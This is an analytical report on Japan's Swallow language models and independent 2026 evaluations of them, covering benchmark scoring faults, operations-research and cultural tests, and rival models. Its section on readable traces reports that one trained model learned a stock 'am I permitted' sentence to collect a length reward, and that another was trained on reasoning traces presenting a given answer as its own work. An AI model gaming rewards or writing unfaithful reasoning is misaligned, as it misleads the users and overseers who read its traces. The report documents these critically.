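ELYZA's model did well on MMLU-ProX, GPQA and MATH-100 but badly on JHumanEval, where ELYZA itself had reported a better result. The Swallow team investigated and found two formatting faults in the model's output. It sometimes wrote text after the closing marks of a code block without a space or new line between them, and sometimes wrote the marker that ends its reasoning more than once. The software did not handle either fault, so it could extract a correct program improperly and mark it as wrong.

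The team disclosed this and says it may have underestimated the model's programming ability. The effect on the ranking could be large. JHumanEval is one of the seven tests in the Japanese average, so if the format lowered the ELYZA model's score on it by 30 points, it lowered the average by 4.3 points, more than the gap between Qwen3 Swallow 32B and GPT-OSS Swallow 120B.

A strict rule is defensible, since the same faults might cause errors in a customer's software. But the team was less strict about MBPP, a programming test it dropped after its own rewritten code taught a model to change the names of functions. Any test program suits the output its developers expected. The Swallow team could also correct its own models' formatting before releasing them, whereas ELYZA had released its model months before the test program existed.

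## Tests by outsiders, March to December 2026

The Swallow team had marked ELYZA's model down partly for how it formatted its programs. Qwen3 Swallow later lost marks in a similar way in *JOR-Bench* (Jinnai, 2026), a large test by Yuu Jinnai, a researcher at the Tokyo internet company CyberAgent. *JOR-Bench* tests operations research, the mathematics of finding the best plan under constraints, with 1,319 problems from five English collections. Jinnai translated the problems into Japanese with gpt-oss-120b, corrected the translations by hand and tested seven models in both languages.

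In one problem, an accounting firm needs 500 hours of work and has $15,000. A full-time worker supplies 8 hours per shift for $300, and a part-time worker supplies 4 hours for $100. The task is to minimize the total number of workers. The best plan is 25 full-time and 75 part-time workers, who supply exactly 500 hours for exactly $15,000. The expected answer is the total, 100.

The model must write a Python program that solves the problem with OR-Tools, a free optimisation library, and prints only the final value. The test software extracts the program from a marked code block, runs it for up to five minutes and checks the number it prints. A model can therefore interpret the problem correctly and still fail if it omits the code block, calls a function that no longer exists or prints "25 75" instead of 100.

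The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with Alibaba's model first and Swallow's second. Jinnai used the finished Swallow models from the February release and did not test GPT-OSS Swallow.

| Set | 8B, English | 8B, Japanese | 32B, English | 32B, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR (factories and logistics) | 35.0 / 27.0 | 48.5 / 23.2 | 53.0 / 48.0 | 55.6 / 50.5 |
| MAMO Complex LP (linear problems) | 38.9 / 12.3 | 34.5 / 10.5 | 50.2 / 28.6 | 50.0 / 37.5 |
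| NL4OPT (small linear problems) | 76.7 / 45.7 | 78.4 / 46.5 | 80.0 / 43.3 | 70.6 / 42.9 |
| OptiBench (includes nonlinear problems) | 57.9 / 33.1 | 62.0 / 31.7 | 61.8 / 40.7 | 58.8 / 41.7 |
| OptMATH (hard scheduling and similar) | 10.4 / 7.3 | 13.3 / 7.2 | 25.9 / 42.0 | 19.5 / 45.1 |

Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3 Swallow 8B on every set in both languages, by an average of 18.7 points in English and 23.5 in Japanese. Qwen3-32B won on four sets, but Qwen3 Swallow 32B won on OptMATH by 16.1 points in English and 25.6 in Japanese. OptMATH has roughly 165 problems, so by a cautious estimate chance could explain a gap of up to about 11 points, and both leads are probably real. IndustryOR has only 100 problems, and Qwen3-32B's lead of about 5 points there could easily be chance.

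### Bad reasoning or bad programs?

Jinnai breaks down the two 8B models' failures on MAMO. The last row of the table below is what remains after the three outcomes Jinnai lists, and would include wrong numbers, other crashes and programs that ran out of time.

| Outcome on MAMO (%) | Qwen3-8B, English | Swallow 8B, English | Qwen3-8B, Japanese | Swallow 8B, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.9 | 12.3 | 34.5 | 10.5 |
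| No code block | 20.7 | 37.9 | 23.0 | 47.5 |
| Outdated part of OR-Tools | 31.0 | 18.7 | 30.5 | 14.0 |
| Everything else | 9.4 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 28.0 |

Both models failed more than half the time for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Swallow more often produced no code block, and Qwen more often used an outdated part of the library. These differences largely cancel out, so the two faults together account for only 4.9 points of Swallow's 26.6-point deficit to Qwen in English and 8.0 points of its 24.0-point deficit in Japanese. Most of the gap is in the last row, where possible causes include bad reasoning and further trouble with the library.

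The appendix suggests that the library matters a great deal. Jinnai gave five of the models the same 203 MAMO problems to solve with two other Python libraries, PuLP and Pyomo. The English scores come first, then the Japanese.

| Model | OR-Tools | PuLP | Pyomo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 / 34.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 3.9 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 12.3 / 10.5 | 13.8 / 11.8 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.2 / 50.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 2.5 |
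| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 28.6 / 37.5 | 31.5 / 27.1 | 12.3 / 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.9 / 73.5 | 70.4 / 73.9 | 64.5 / 59.1 |

The mathematics is the same whichever library the program uses, yet Qwen3-32B solved half the problems with one library and 2% with another. Swallow scored higher at both sizes with PuLP. The scores therefore reflect each model's knowledge of a particular library as much as its ability to formulate a problem, and a company choosing between the models should test them with the library it plans to use.

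Jinnai does not state how many tokens the models could write. In a related study, Jinnai allowed 4,096, an eighth of what the Swallow team allows in its own tests. With a limit that low, some responses would lack a code block because the software cut off the model's reasoning before it reached its reply.

### Why Japanese text may not be the cause

The Qwen3 and Swallow models that Jinnai compares differ in their post-training, including their teachers, as well as in Japanese CPT. Jinnai presents the comparison as a measure of the effect of Japanese CPT, but two of Jinnai's results suggest that the differences in post-training mattered.

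Swallow's teacher, gpt-oss-120b, had the highest OptMATH score of the seven models but scored only 17.6% in English and 21.2% in Japanese on NL4OPT, a much easier test. In 78% of its NL4OPT failures, it printed the quantities ("25 75") when the test required the total. Swallow 32B beat Qwen3-32B only on OptMATH, and in English it lost by the most on NL4OPT, where its teacher did worst. Swallow may have learned both its strength on OptMATH and the habit of printing quantities from gpt-oss-120b's answers. This is a guess, because Jinnai does not break down Swallow's errors on NL4OPT. IndustryOR and MAMO do not fit the pattern, because the teacher scored even higher there than on OptMATH and Swallow 32B still lost to Qwen3-32B.

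The other result comes from CAT-Thinking, which Jinnai made by training Qwen3 Swallow 8B further. It scored 85.2% on MAMO in English, compared with 12.3% for Swallow 8B, and 64.0% on OptMATH, compared with 7.3%. The two models share the same Japanese CPT, so later training could fix whatever limited Swallow 8B's scores. The comparison isn't fair, though, because CAT-Thinking's training covered mathematical formulation and seems to have included problems for OR-Tools.

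A cleaner experiment would be to apply the same post-training to Qwen3-8B-Base and to the CPT version of Qwen3 Swallow 8B. Both are public, so an outside group with enough computing power could run it.

Averaged over all the models and sets, scores on Japanese questions were within half a point of those on English ones. Swallow 32B did 8.9 points better in Japanese on MAMO, but 4.4 points worse with PuLP and 6.4 points worse with Pyomo, so it is unclear whether Japanese training helped.

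Swallow 32B solved 42% of OptMATH problems in English and 45% in Japanese, but only 19% in both languages. This is about the overlap expected if success in one language were unrelated to success in the other. Such a low overlap is hard to explain, because some problems are presumably harder than others in any language. Jinnai suggests that the two languages help the model solve different problems. Running the test twice in English would show whether the model's results vary this much within one language. Another useful check would be whether the English and Japanese problems were matched correctly.

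### Training Swallow to reason in Japanese

CAT-Thinking writes its reasoning traces in Japanese, whereas Swallow writes them mostly in English, as its teacher did. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes the three stages in which Jinnai trained CAT-Thinking.

Jinnai first fine-tuned Qwen3 Swallow 8B on mathematics and programming examples whose traces gpt-oss-120b had translated into Japanese. Jinnai deliberately stopped this stage early so that the model would not merely imitate translated English.

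Jinnai then trained the model with GRPO, giving partial credit for marking its trace correctly, for reasoning in Japanese and for answering correctly. This provided the variation in reward that GRPO needs. If all four answers to a problem were wrong but one of them reasoned in Japanese, training could still reinforce that one. Fine-tuning the model first also helped, reducing the average share of batches with no variation in reward from 58% to less than 7%.

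In the last stage, the model had to give a correct answer in exactly the right format to earn the reward.

Swallow switched to Japanese reasoning in all of its traces within a few hundred steps of GRPO. Jinnai then gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B the same fine-tuning and partial-credit stage. After 4,000 steps, 6 of 192 traces contained Japanese, and after 15,000 steps it was still 6. Those traces came from problems that asked for an explanation in Japanese.

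Jinnai concludes that Japanese CPT is necessary for the method to work, but the contrast between Swallow and Qwen, though striking, doesn't establish this. Unlike Qwen, Swallow 8B had already trained on the dataset that the fine-tuning examples came from, with the same questions but English traces. It had also been through its own SFT and reinforcement learning. In a preliminary comparison, the finished Swallow model had a lower training error on Japanese traces than the CPT-only version, so the later stages seem to have helped as well.

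If Qwen almost never reasoned in Japanese after the short fine-tuning, GRPO would have had very little Japanese reasoning to reinforce, even over 15,000 steps. Longer fine-tuning might have been enough, but Jinnai did not try it. Jinnai also makes the weaker claim that Japanese CPT "significantly helps", which the experiment does support.

Jinnai's analysis of the models' internal states gives the weaker claim some further support. It used the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into the tokens the model would favour at that point. At the start of a trace, Qwen switched to English tokens in earlier layers than Swallow did. Swallow and CAT-Thinking followed similar paths until the last few layers, where only Swallow switched to English. The method can't reliably tell Japanese from Chinese, because the two languages share many characters.

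The 100% figure depends on a very loose test. Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained at least one hiragana character, so an English trace that quoted 吾輩は猫である would pass. By this measure, 73% of Swallow's traces and 34% of Qwen's on the Japanese GPQA were Japanese, but many of these may be English traces that quote the question. This is less of a problem for CAT-Thinking, which passed even when the questions were in English, and the sample traces that Jinnai prints are entirely in Japanese.

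### The cost in accuracy

CAT-Thinking roughly kept up with Swallow and Qwen3-8B on most of the English tests of mathematics, science and programming, but fell behind on the Japanese versions of GPQA and the mathematics test PolyMath. Jinnai concludes that a model that reasons in English is still the stronger choice overall. Jinnai thinks the likely cause is that most of the training problems were in English, even though the traces were in Japanese.

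The downside may be larger than these results suggest, because every model had to finish its trace and reply within 4,096 tokens. CAT-Thinking had learned to be brief because its training had limits of 4,096 and 4,200 tokens, whereas Swallow's reinforcement learning had allowed about six times as many.

On one multiple-choice biology question that both models answered correctly, CAT-Thinking's trace had 1,646 characters and Qwen's had 11,963. The difference is smaller in tokens, because a Japanese character usually uses more of a token than an English letter. At typical rates, the traces would be about 1,000 and 3,000 tokens long. Qwen still used most of its token limit on this question, and could have run out before answering a harder one. With the Swallow team's own token limit, Swallow and Qwen would probably score higher, while CAT-Thinking might gain little.

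### What a readable trace is good for

Jinnai argues that Japanese traces let users follow how a model reached its answer, let developers see where it went wrong, and let people in Japan audit it without reading thousands of words of English. A hospital administrator in Osaka, for example, is more likely to notice that a model has misread a dosage rule if the mistake appears in Japanese.

This only works if the trace reflects how the model arrived at its answer, and Jinnai warns that it may not. For example, 643 of 758 CAT-Thinking traces began with the question of whether the model was permitted to solve the problem. The answer was usually yes, because the problem did not fall into any prohibited category. A reader could easily mistake this for a safety check. According to Jinnai, the partial-credit stage gave no reward for traces shorter than ten tokens, and the model learned a stock sentence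 that always met the minimum length.

A second model, CAT-Paws, raises a more serious doubt because it may have learned to write readable Japanese reasoning that presents a given answer as its own. Jinnai trained it to use tools, which Swallow's developers had not done, and needed examples of Japanese reasoning that led to the right tool request. To get them, Jinnai put the correct request in the model's instructions and had the model write a trace. The traces read as if the model had worked out the request itself, and did not mention that it had been given the answer. Jinnai notes that such unfaithful reasoning is a problem in a deployed system, but used 5,000 of these examples for training.

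The tool training helped somewhat, but not enough to make CAT-Paws good enough for real customers. In a simulated telecom help desk, it completed 19.6% of the tasks in Japanese, compared with 16.8% for Qwen3-8B.

### Knowledge of Japanese life and language

Jinnai ran three more tests to find out whether reasoning in Japanese improves a model's grasp of Japanese culture. In JCM, the model judges whether the behaviour in 3,992 everyday situations in Japan is morally acceptable. ECM-JA is a Japanese translation of similar judgements written by people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Jubaku tests for cultural bias.

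| Test (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 Swallow 8B | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCM | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| ECM-JA | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Jubaku | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

CAT-Thinking scored below Swallow on all three. Jinnai writes in the summary that it did worse than the baseline models, but it beat Qwen3-8B by 15.9 points on JCM. Its scores fell on both the Western and the Japanese judgements, so Jinnai suspects that heavy training on mathematics and code weakened its social judgement in general.

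For the February release, the comparison with Qwen matters more. Swallow beat Qwen on all three tests, and its 17.5-point lead on JCM is far too large to be chance. Its lead on the Western judgements was only 3.0 points, so most of Swallow's gain seems specific to Japan. These results are good independent support for the developers' claim that they added knowledge of Japan, and they come from a researcher whose other study mostly favoured Qwen.

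Pronunciation also depends on knowing Japanese well. The characters 米原発 are pronounced completely differently depending on whether they mean "American nuclear power plant" or "departing from Maibara". In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion*, Koriyama (2026), who also works at CyberAgent, had models write the pronunciation of 3,000 sentences in kana, the Japanese phonetic characters, and compared the results with hand-checked readings.

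Qwen3 Swallow 32B got 9.30% of the characters wrong, just over half of Qwen3-32B's 17.07%. OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-20b did better, at 7.95%. The older Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B and OpenJTalk, a conventional pronunciation program, did much better, at 2.85% and 1.03% respectively. Koriyama did not test GPT-OSS Swallow.

Koriyama reports running the models with reasoning turned off or at low effort. Qwen3 Swallow has no such switch, and Koriyama does not say which version of the 32B model was used or how it was kept from reasoning. This may not matter much, since turning reasoning on made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B.

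Swallow's advantage disappeared in a test of verb meanings, where it and Qwen3 were effectively level. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) uses pairs of sentences in which the same verb describes different situations. In an English example, a man leaves the bank after talking with a friend in one sentence and at the age of sixty in the other, and the model has to identify the sentence in which he gives up his job. On 500 Japanese items, Swallow 8B scored 84.0% and Qwen3-8B 85.0%, while Swallow 32B scored 93.2% and Qwen3-32B 93.9%. Changing the wording of the prompt moved the 8B scores by more than the gap between them.

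Yano and Sasano of Nagoya University conclude that training on Japanese text does not necessarily improve this kind of understanding. However, when they had the models identify the type of situation a sentence describes, Swallow led by 9.8 points at 8B and 5.0 at 32B. Their conclusion may hold only for the multiple-choice questions, where Qwen3-32B was already within about a point of the human score and had little room to improve.

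### Engineering, medicine and brain research

Among these studies, only *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (Yasuno, 2026) tested GPT-OSS Swallow's answers. It put 100 questions about Japan's technical standards for rivers, dams and erosion control to three systems that run on a single desktop computer. Another AI model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored each answer from 0 to 3.

| System | Swallow model | Average mark | Time per answer |
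|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | GPT-OSS Swallow 20B, 4-bit copy | 2.29 | 42 seconds |
| Model with facts from a database of the standards | GPT-OSS Swallow 20B, 4-bit copy | 2.62 | 31 seconds |
| Model fine-tuned on 715 questions and answers | Llama 3 Swallow 8B, from 2024 | 2.92 | 14 seconds |

The winner is an older Swallow model, so its score is not evidence of the February release's quality. The 20B contributed to the result by writing the 715 questions and answers from facts in the database.

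Yasuno interprets the result as evidence that specialised training matters more than size. But the comparison was unequal, because Yasuno's prompt started the 20B model at its final answer, which prevented it from writing a reasoning trace and so removed its main advantage. Without a setting that penalises repetition, the model sometimes wrote the same phrase more than 300 times. Even with the penalty, three of its 100 answers collapsed into repetition. The forced start and the compression may both have contributed, and anyone who runs a compressed copy in this way risks the same problem.

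The judge marked each answer without a correct one to compare it with, so it could have missed a confidently worded mistake about a dam inspection rule. Yasuno also did not test the original gpt-oss-20b, so the results can't show whether Swallow's training helped.

Medical-GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B is a version of the 120B further trained on a mix of general text, biomedical papers, medical questions and text in the style of clinical guidelines. It probably comes from the Swallow team itself, since its page gives its address under tokyotech-llm, the account through which the team publishes its models. It scored 0.70 on IgakuQA, which uses questions from Japan's medical licensing exams, and between 0.51 and 0.73 on seven other medical tests. The page lists no scores for the original 120B, so it is unclear how much the medical training added. It describes the model as a research tool that has not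 been validated as a medical device.

Researchers have also used the new models for purposes other than evaluating them. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) used existing brain scans of seven Japanese speakers in conversation. They measured how well the internal states of three Swallow models, including the experimental SFT version of GPT-OSS Swallow 20B, predicted the speakers' brain activity. Such a study needs access to every layer of a model, which open weights provide but commercial chatbots do not.

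None of these studies tested whether a Swallow model refuses dangerous requests. Jubaku comes closest to a safety test. Swallow 8B's score of 97.9% on it is encouraging about cultural bias, but doesn't show how the model would respond to a request for help with a crime.

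## Open models released later in 2026, and how Swallow compares

The Swallow Project's "best in size" claims were as of February 2026, and competing models followed soon after. The project added NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super to its leaderboard in March, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and the Japanese LLM-jp-4 on 8 May. The table pairs these models with Swallow models of similar size and lists the release dates given on the leaderboard.

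| Swallow model | Newer models of similar size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | Qwen3.5-9B (2 March), Gemma 4 E4B (2 April), LLM-jp-4 8B (3 April) |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B, Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (16 February), Gemma 4 26B-A4B (2 April), LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (3 April) |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | Qwen3.5-27B (16 February), Gemma 4 31B (2 April) |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (16 February), Nemotron 3 Super 120B-A12B (12 March) |

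Based on these dates, three of the Qwen3.5 models came out four days before Swallow, but the project did not add them until May, so it made its February claims without accounting for them.

Size limits based on the parameter counts in model names also matter more now. Qwen3.5-9B falls just outside a limit of 8B, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B just outside one of 120B. A Swallow model could therefore keep first place in its size class even if a slightly larger model that runs on the same computer did better. The limit for Qwen3 Swallow 32B doesn't exclude Qwen3.5-27B or Gemma 4 31B.

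The May scores are not comparable with February averages such as the 32B's 0.609. Besides changing the judge and the decoding, the project replaced MATH-100 with harder Japanese problems from the PolyMath test and dropped the older LiveCodeBench problems. Three of the eight tests in the Japanese average now cover translation or knowledge of Japan, compared with three of seven in February.

The leaderboard's charts compare Swallow with the newer models on each test, including JamC-QA. But the May announcement neither repeats the February claims nor discusses whether Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 has caught up on knowledge of Japan. The February claims therefore need checking against the charts before anyone repeats them for a later date.

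### An outside run of the same software

Some task-by-task scores come from the page for *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1* (kappa here), a model that third-intelligence built by training LLM-jp-4 further. Third-intelligence ran an earlier set of tests from swallow-evaluation-instruct on kappa and four other models. The tests included JEMHopQA, the older test of knowledge in Japanese, but not JamC-QA. None of the models was a Swallow model, but one was Alibaba's July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the Swallow team's February comparison did not include.

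| Test (%) | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | kappa | gpt-oss-20b | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEMHopQA | 63.9 | 63.3 | 47.4 | 23.3 | 56.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, Japanese | 67.6 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 57.4 | 75.5 |
| MATH-100, Japanese | 86.9 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 80.8 | 97.0 |
| MT-Bench, Japanese | 92.7 | 93.4 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, English | 69.6 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 80.4 |
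| GPQA Diamond, English | 49.0 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 59.1 | 71.2 |
| AIME, English | 38.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 88.3 |

The last column casts doubt on the February claim that Qwen3 Swallow 32B was the best open model of its size in English. The 32B averaged 0.792 over six English tests. Alibaba's July model averages 0.800 on the three of those tests that third-intelligence ran, so it would need an average of only 0.784 on the other three to match the 32B. One of those three is MATH-500, which should be easy for a model that solved 53 of 60 AIME problems. However, the two teams may have used different settings.

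The Swallow Project reported a 23.3-point AIME gain for GPT-OSS Swallow 20B over gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI reports a score of about 76% for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, but third-intelligence measured 56.7%. Adding the gain to OpenAI's figure would put the Swallow model at about 99%. If the Swallow team's baseline was instead close to third-intelligence's, the Swallow model would have scored about 80%, close to OpenAI's figure for the original. The lower score is more plausible, which supports the suspicion that gpt-oss underperformed in the Swallow team's test.

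The baseline also needs some caution because Third-intelligence ran gpt-oss-20b, Nemotron and Qwen through OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosting companies. Third-intelligence warns that some hosts may run compressed copies of the models. It does not state gpt-oss's reasoning effort, and low effort would reduce the AIME score.

LLM-jp-4 scored 8 points higher than Qwen and 17 points higher than gpt-oss-20b on knowledge of Japan. Multilingual models, at least those of this size, had not closed that gap by mid-2025. It is unclear from these scores whether Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 has closed it since.

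### LLM-jp-4 and LLM-jp-4.1

LLM-jp, a research community organised by Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), trains its models from scratch. According to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs*, LLM-jp trained the first two LLM-jp-4 models on ABCI 3.0, the supercomputer the Swallow team also used. They use the designs of Llama 2 and Qwen3's MoE models, but not their parameters.

Although the model was trained from scratch in Japan, its corpus is mostly English. Of about 19.5 trillion tokens, 17.8 trillion are English and 700 billion, or 3.6%, are Japanese. That is still more than seven times the Japanese web text in the Qwen3 Swallow run. NII tested different proportions and trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, so the Japanese share of the text it used may have been higher or lower than 3.6%.

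Training continued on another 1.2 trillion tokens, a mix of the same corpus and text written by language models, including instructions. Fine-tuning then used 22 Japanese and English datasets.

The 8B scored 7.54 out of 10 on NII's Japanese MT-Bench and the 32B-A3B scored 7.82, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Both scored higher than gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, third-intelligence also found the 32B-A3B ahead of gpt-oss-20b, so its lead in conversation does not depend on one judge.

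LLM-jp-4 also has published safety results, which the Swallow models lack. LLM-jp tested the 8B model on AnswerCarefully, a set of Japanese safety questions. At medium effort it scored 3.69, slightly above gpt-oss-20b's 3.55 and well below GPT-5.4's 4.43. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, so its score may be inflated.

LLMC, NII's centre for language models, released the improved LLM-jp-4.1 models on 28 September. According to LLMC's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), they keep the earlier pre-training but change the post-training to add tool use, improve science and mathematics, and correct a tendency to answer questions that users had not asked. 春夏冬's *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応* (2026) puts the post-training at about 35 billion tokens, three times as many as before. Qwen3 Swallow was trained on a similar amount of instruction text with reasoning traces,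 but during CPT.

| | LLM-jp-4.1 | February Swallow models |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 8.6B dense, 32B MoE, 33.2B dense | 8B and 32B dense; 20B, 30B and 120B MoE |
| Starting point | LLM-jp-4, trained from scratch | gpt-oss or Qwen3 |
| Main training by the Japanese team | About 11.7 trillion tokens for the 8B and 32B MoE | 0.21 or 0.42 trillion tokens |
| Tool use | Yes | The team did not train it |
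| Reinforcement learning | Planned for LLM-jp-4.2 | Yes, on mathematics |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

LLMC also used swallow-evaluation-instruct, and reports that the new models beat LLM-jp-4 models of the same size in mathematics, science and following instructions. The announcement gives no scores and no comparison with Swallow, so it can't be used to rank the two families.

The kappa model gives a rough idea of what reinforcement learning might add to LLM-jp-4. After more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, it solved three more AIME problems and 12 more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, though chance could explain both gains. It remained well behind gpt-oss-20b on both tests, so the short second round of training did not make up for its weaker start.

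### Retrain a foreign model or start from scratch?

LLM-jp-4 8B trained on about 56 times as many tokens as Qwen3 Swallow 8B did in continual pre-training, and the two models are almost the same size. When a better foreign model appears, a team like Swallow's can therefore retrain from it using roughly 2% of the compute needed to pre-train its own. The retrained model also inherits skills in mathematics and science that models built in Japan still struggle to match.

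The Tokyo company Preferred Networks trains its PLaMo models from scratch. It found that its October model trailed every rival it tested in mathematics, programming and answering questions with web search, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *PFN、国産生成AI「PLaMo 3.1 Prime」公開 Deep Research搭載、閉域でも調査*.

Sakana AI, also in Tokyo, chose to retrain the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano for its Namazu Small, announced on 25 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026), the 30B model had a higher test average than an NVIDIA model four times its size. Nemotron 3 Nano had by far the lowest JEMHopQA score in third-intelligence's tests, so it had a lot of room to improve with Japanese training.

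The strongest reason to train from scratch is control over the data. NII chose text that outsiders can also obtain. If LLM-jp-4 gives the wrong date for a Japanese law, a researcher can search the corpus for the source of the mistake. With Qwen3 Swallow, they could search only the public parts of the Swallow team's data, and none of the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used. Access to the original data would also help a team keep the model from forgetting what it had learned when they train it further.

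A team that trains from scratch also does not depend on what foreign companies release. The Swallow team had to work around the missing base versions of gpt-oss and Qwen3-32B. A new foreign release can make a retrained model obsolete within months, as Qwen3 nearly did to the Llama-based Swallow models in 2025.

It is less certain that training from scratch gives a model better knowledge of Japan. LLM-jp-4's JEMHopQA score supports this, as does Oka and colleagues' finding that models trained from scratch did well on local and cultural questions in JamC-QA. But Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B, a retrained model, scored 0.658 on JEMHopQA in August 2025, slightly above LLM-jp-4's 0.639. Because the Swallow model is much larger, the comparison doesn't show which approach works better at equal size.

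The Swallow and LLM-jp teams share people as well as computers. Okazaki leads LLM-jp's group on multimodal models, and Yokota contributes to its work on parallel computing. Both teams also used the Japanese web corpus from the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics. There is a good argument for Japan to fund both approaches, because retraining existing models produces useful ones quickly, and training from scratch maintains the skills Japan would need if foreign developers stopped publishing their models.

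### Medical models and SwaFlow

The Swallow team seems not to have released a general-purpose successor to its February models by early December 2026. It instead adapted the February models to medicine and began a separate line of research.

Medical Qwen3 Swallow 8B is the easier medical model to assess because Swallow LLM published scores for both it and the finished 8B model it started from.

| Medical test | Qwen3 Swallow 8B | Medical version |
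|---|---|---|
| IgakuQA | 0.659 | 0.709 |
| JJSIMQA | 0.589 | 0.710 |
| YakugakuQA | 0.590 | 0.641 |
| MedQA, Japanese | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| MedMCQA, Japanese | 0.510 | 0.546 |
| JUSMLEQA | 0.564 | 0.589 |
| MMLU medical, Japanese | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| JMMLU medical | 0.702 | 0.704 |

The average gain is 4.2 points, and JJSIMQA accounts for more than a third of it. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format, since the training text included medical questions and answers. The team deliberately left out general tests, so the page doesn't show how much general ability the model lost. The model scored about the same on IgakuQA as the medical version of the 120B, which suggests that the larger model gained little from its extra parameters on that test.

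SwaFlow, released in late November, is a flow model. GPT-OSS Swallow and Qwen3 Swallow are autoregressive, so they write one token after another, while a flow model works on all the tokens in a passage at once. It starts with a random point for each position and moves the points in small steps until each is close to the point that represents a token.

SwaFlow's points lie on a sphere with many dimensions, but a circle can show the idea. Suppose "cat" is at 0° and "dog" is at 90°, and the point for one position in the sentence starts at 60°. If the rest of the sentence is becoming about purring, the model might move the point to 40°, then 20°, then close to 0°, where software reads it as "cat". The other points move at the same time, and each affects the rest. An autoregressive model needs 100 steps, one after another, to write 100 tokens, while a flow model might need only 20.

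According to Local Model Watch's *SwaFlow-3B-Instruct公開* (2026), a summary by a Japanese site that tracks open-weight models, the largest SwaFlow model has 3.74 billion parameters, handles only 2,048 tokens at a time and often writes incoherent text. The team also trained autoregressive "twins" on the same data. All of them, even one with just 150 million parameters, beat the final 3B flow model on average in multiple-choice tests. Such tests often compare the probabilities of the options, which an autoregressive model calculates directly, so the format may exaggerate the gap, but it would not explain the incoherent text.

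SwaFlow is not a Japanese model in the way the February models are. The team pre-trained the 3B model on 4 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 Mix, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, using 256 NVIDIA H200 processors, and fine-tuned it on English instructions. Measured roughly by multiplying parameters by tokens, the 3B model took about twice as much compute as the CPT of Qwen3 Swallow 32B. The Swallow team has now also trained a sizeable model from scratch, though to study a method rather than build a product.

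The smaller versions suit that purpose. Local Model Watch's *SwaFlow-500M / SwaFlow-AR-500M公開* (2026) covers a flow model and its autoregressive counterpart, which let researchers compare the two methods directly. The 1.59-billion-parameter version in Local Model Watch's *SwaFlow-1B* (2026) comes with checkpoints from which others can resume training.

*Towards Training Your Language Flow Model from Scratch* (Rombach, 2026) describes FLUNG 8B, another model that takes the same approach, trained on about 1 trillion tokens. In mathematics, programming and following instructions, it is competitive with open discrete diffusion models, which also fill in many tokens at once. A distilled version runs up to 13 times as fast as the full model, which would be useful for long reasoning traces if flow models learned to reason well enough.

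### Qwen4 as a rival and a starting point

Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, is the newest open Qwen model and a rival to Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B. Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026) reports that it accepts text, images and video and handles up to 1,048,576 tokens, 32 times the context length used to train the Swallow models. Users can choose between three levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off. Like Swallow, it has an Apache 2.0 licence.

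Its name understates its size. Besides 35 billion main parameters, it has a table of about 20 billion more that stores information about short runs of tokens, for a total of roughly 56 billion. At four bits each, these would take 28 GB, nearly twice the 15 GB for Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B, although the two models' names suggest similar sizes.

The May leaderboard predates Qwen4, and Alibaba does not single out Japanese as a strength in its launch material. No shared test results are available to rank Qwen4 against Swallow. Qwen4 is probably better at long tasks with tools, because Alibaba designed it for them and the Swallow team did not train its models to use tools. Running JamC-QA on Qwen4 would show whether it answers questions about Japan more accurately than Swallow.

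The licence would also allow the Swallow team to build on Qwen4, but the model's design could make that difficult. Three-quarters of Qwen4's 40 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, and the rest look back at only selected tokens. Fujii had to replace libraries and rewrite code because of one added number in gpt-oss's attention. Qwen4 changes much more, so a Japanese version may have to wait until the training software supports it.
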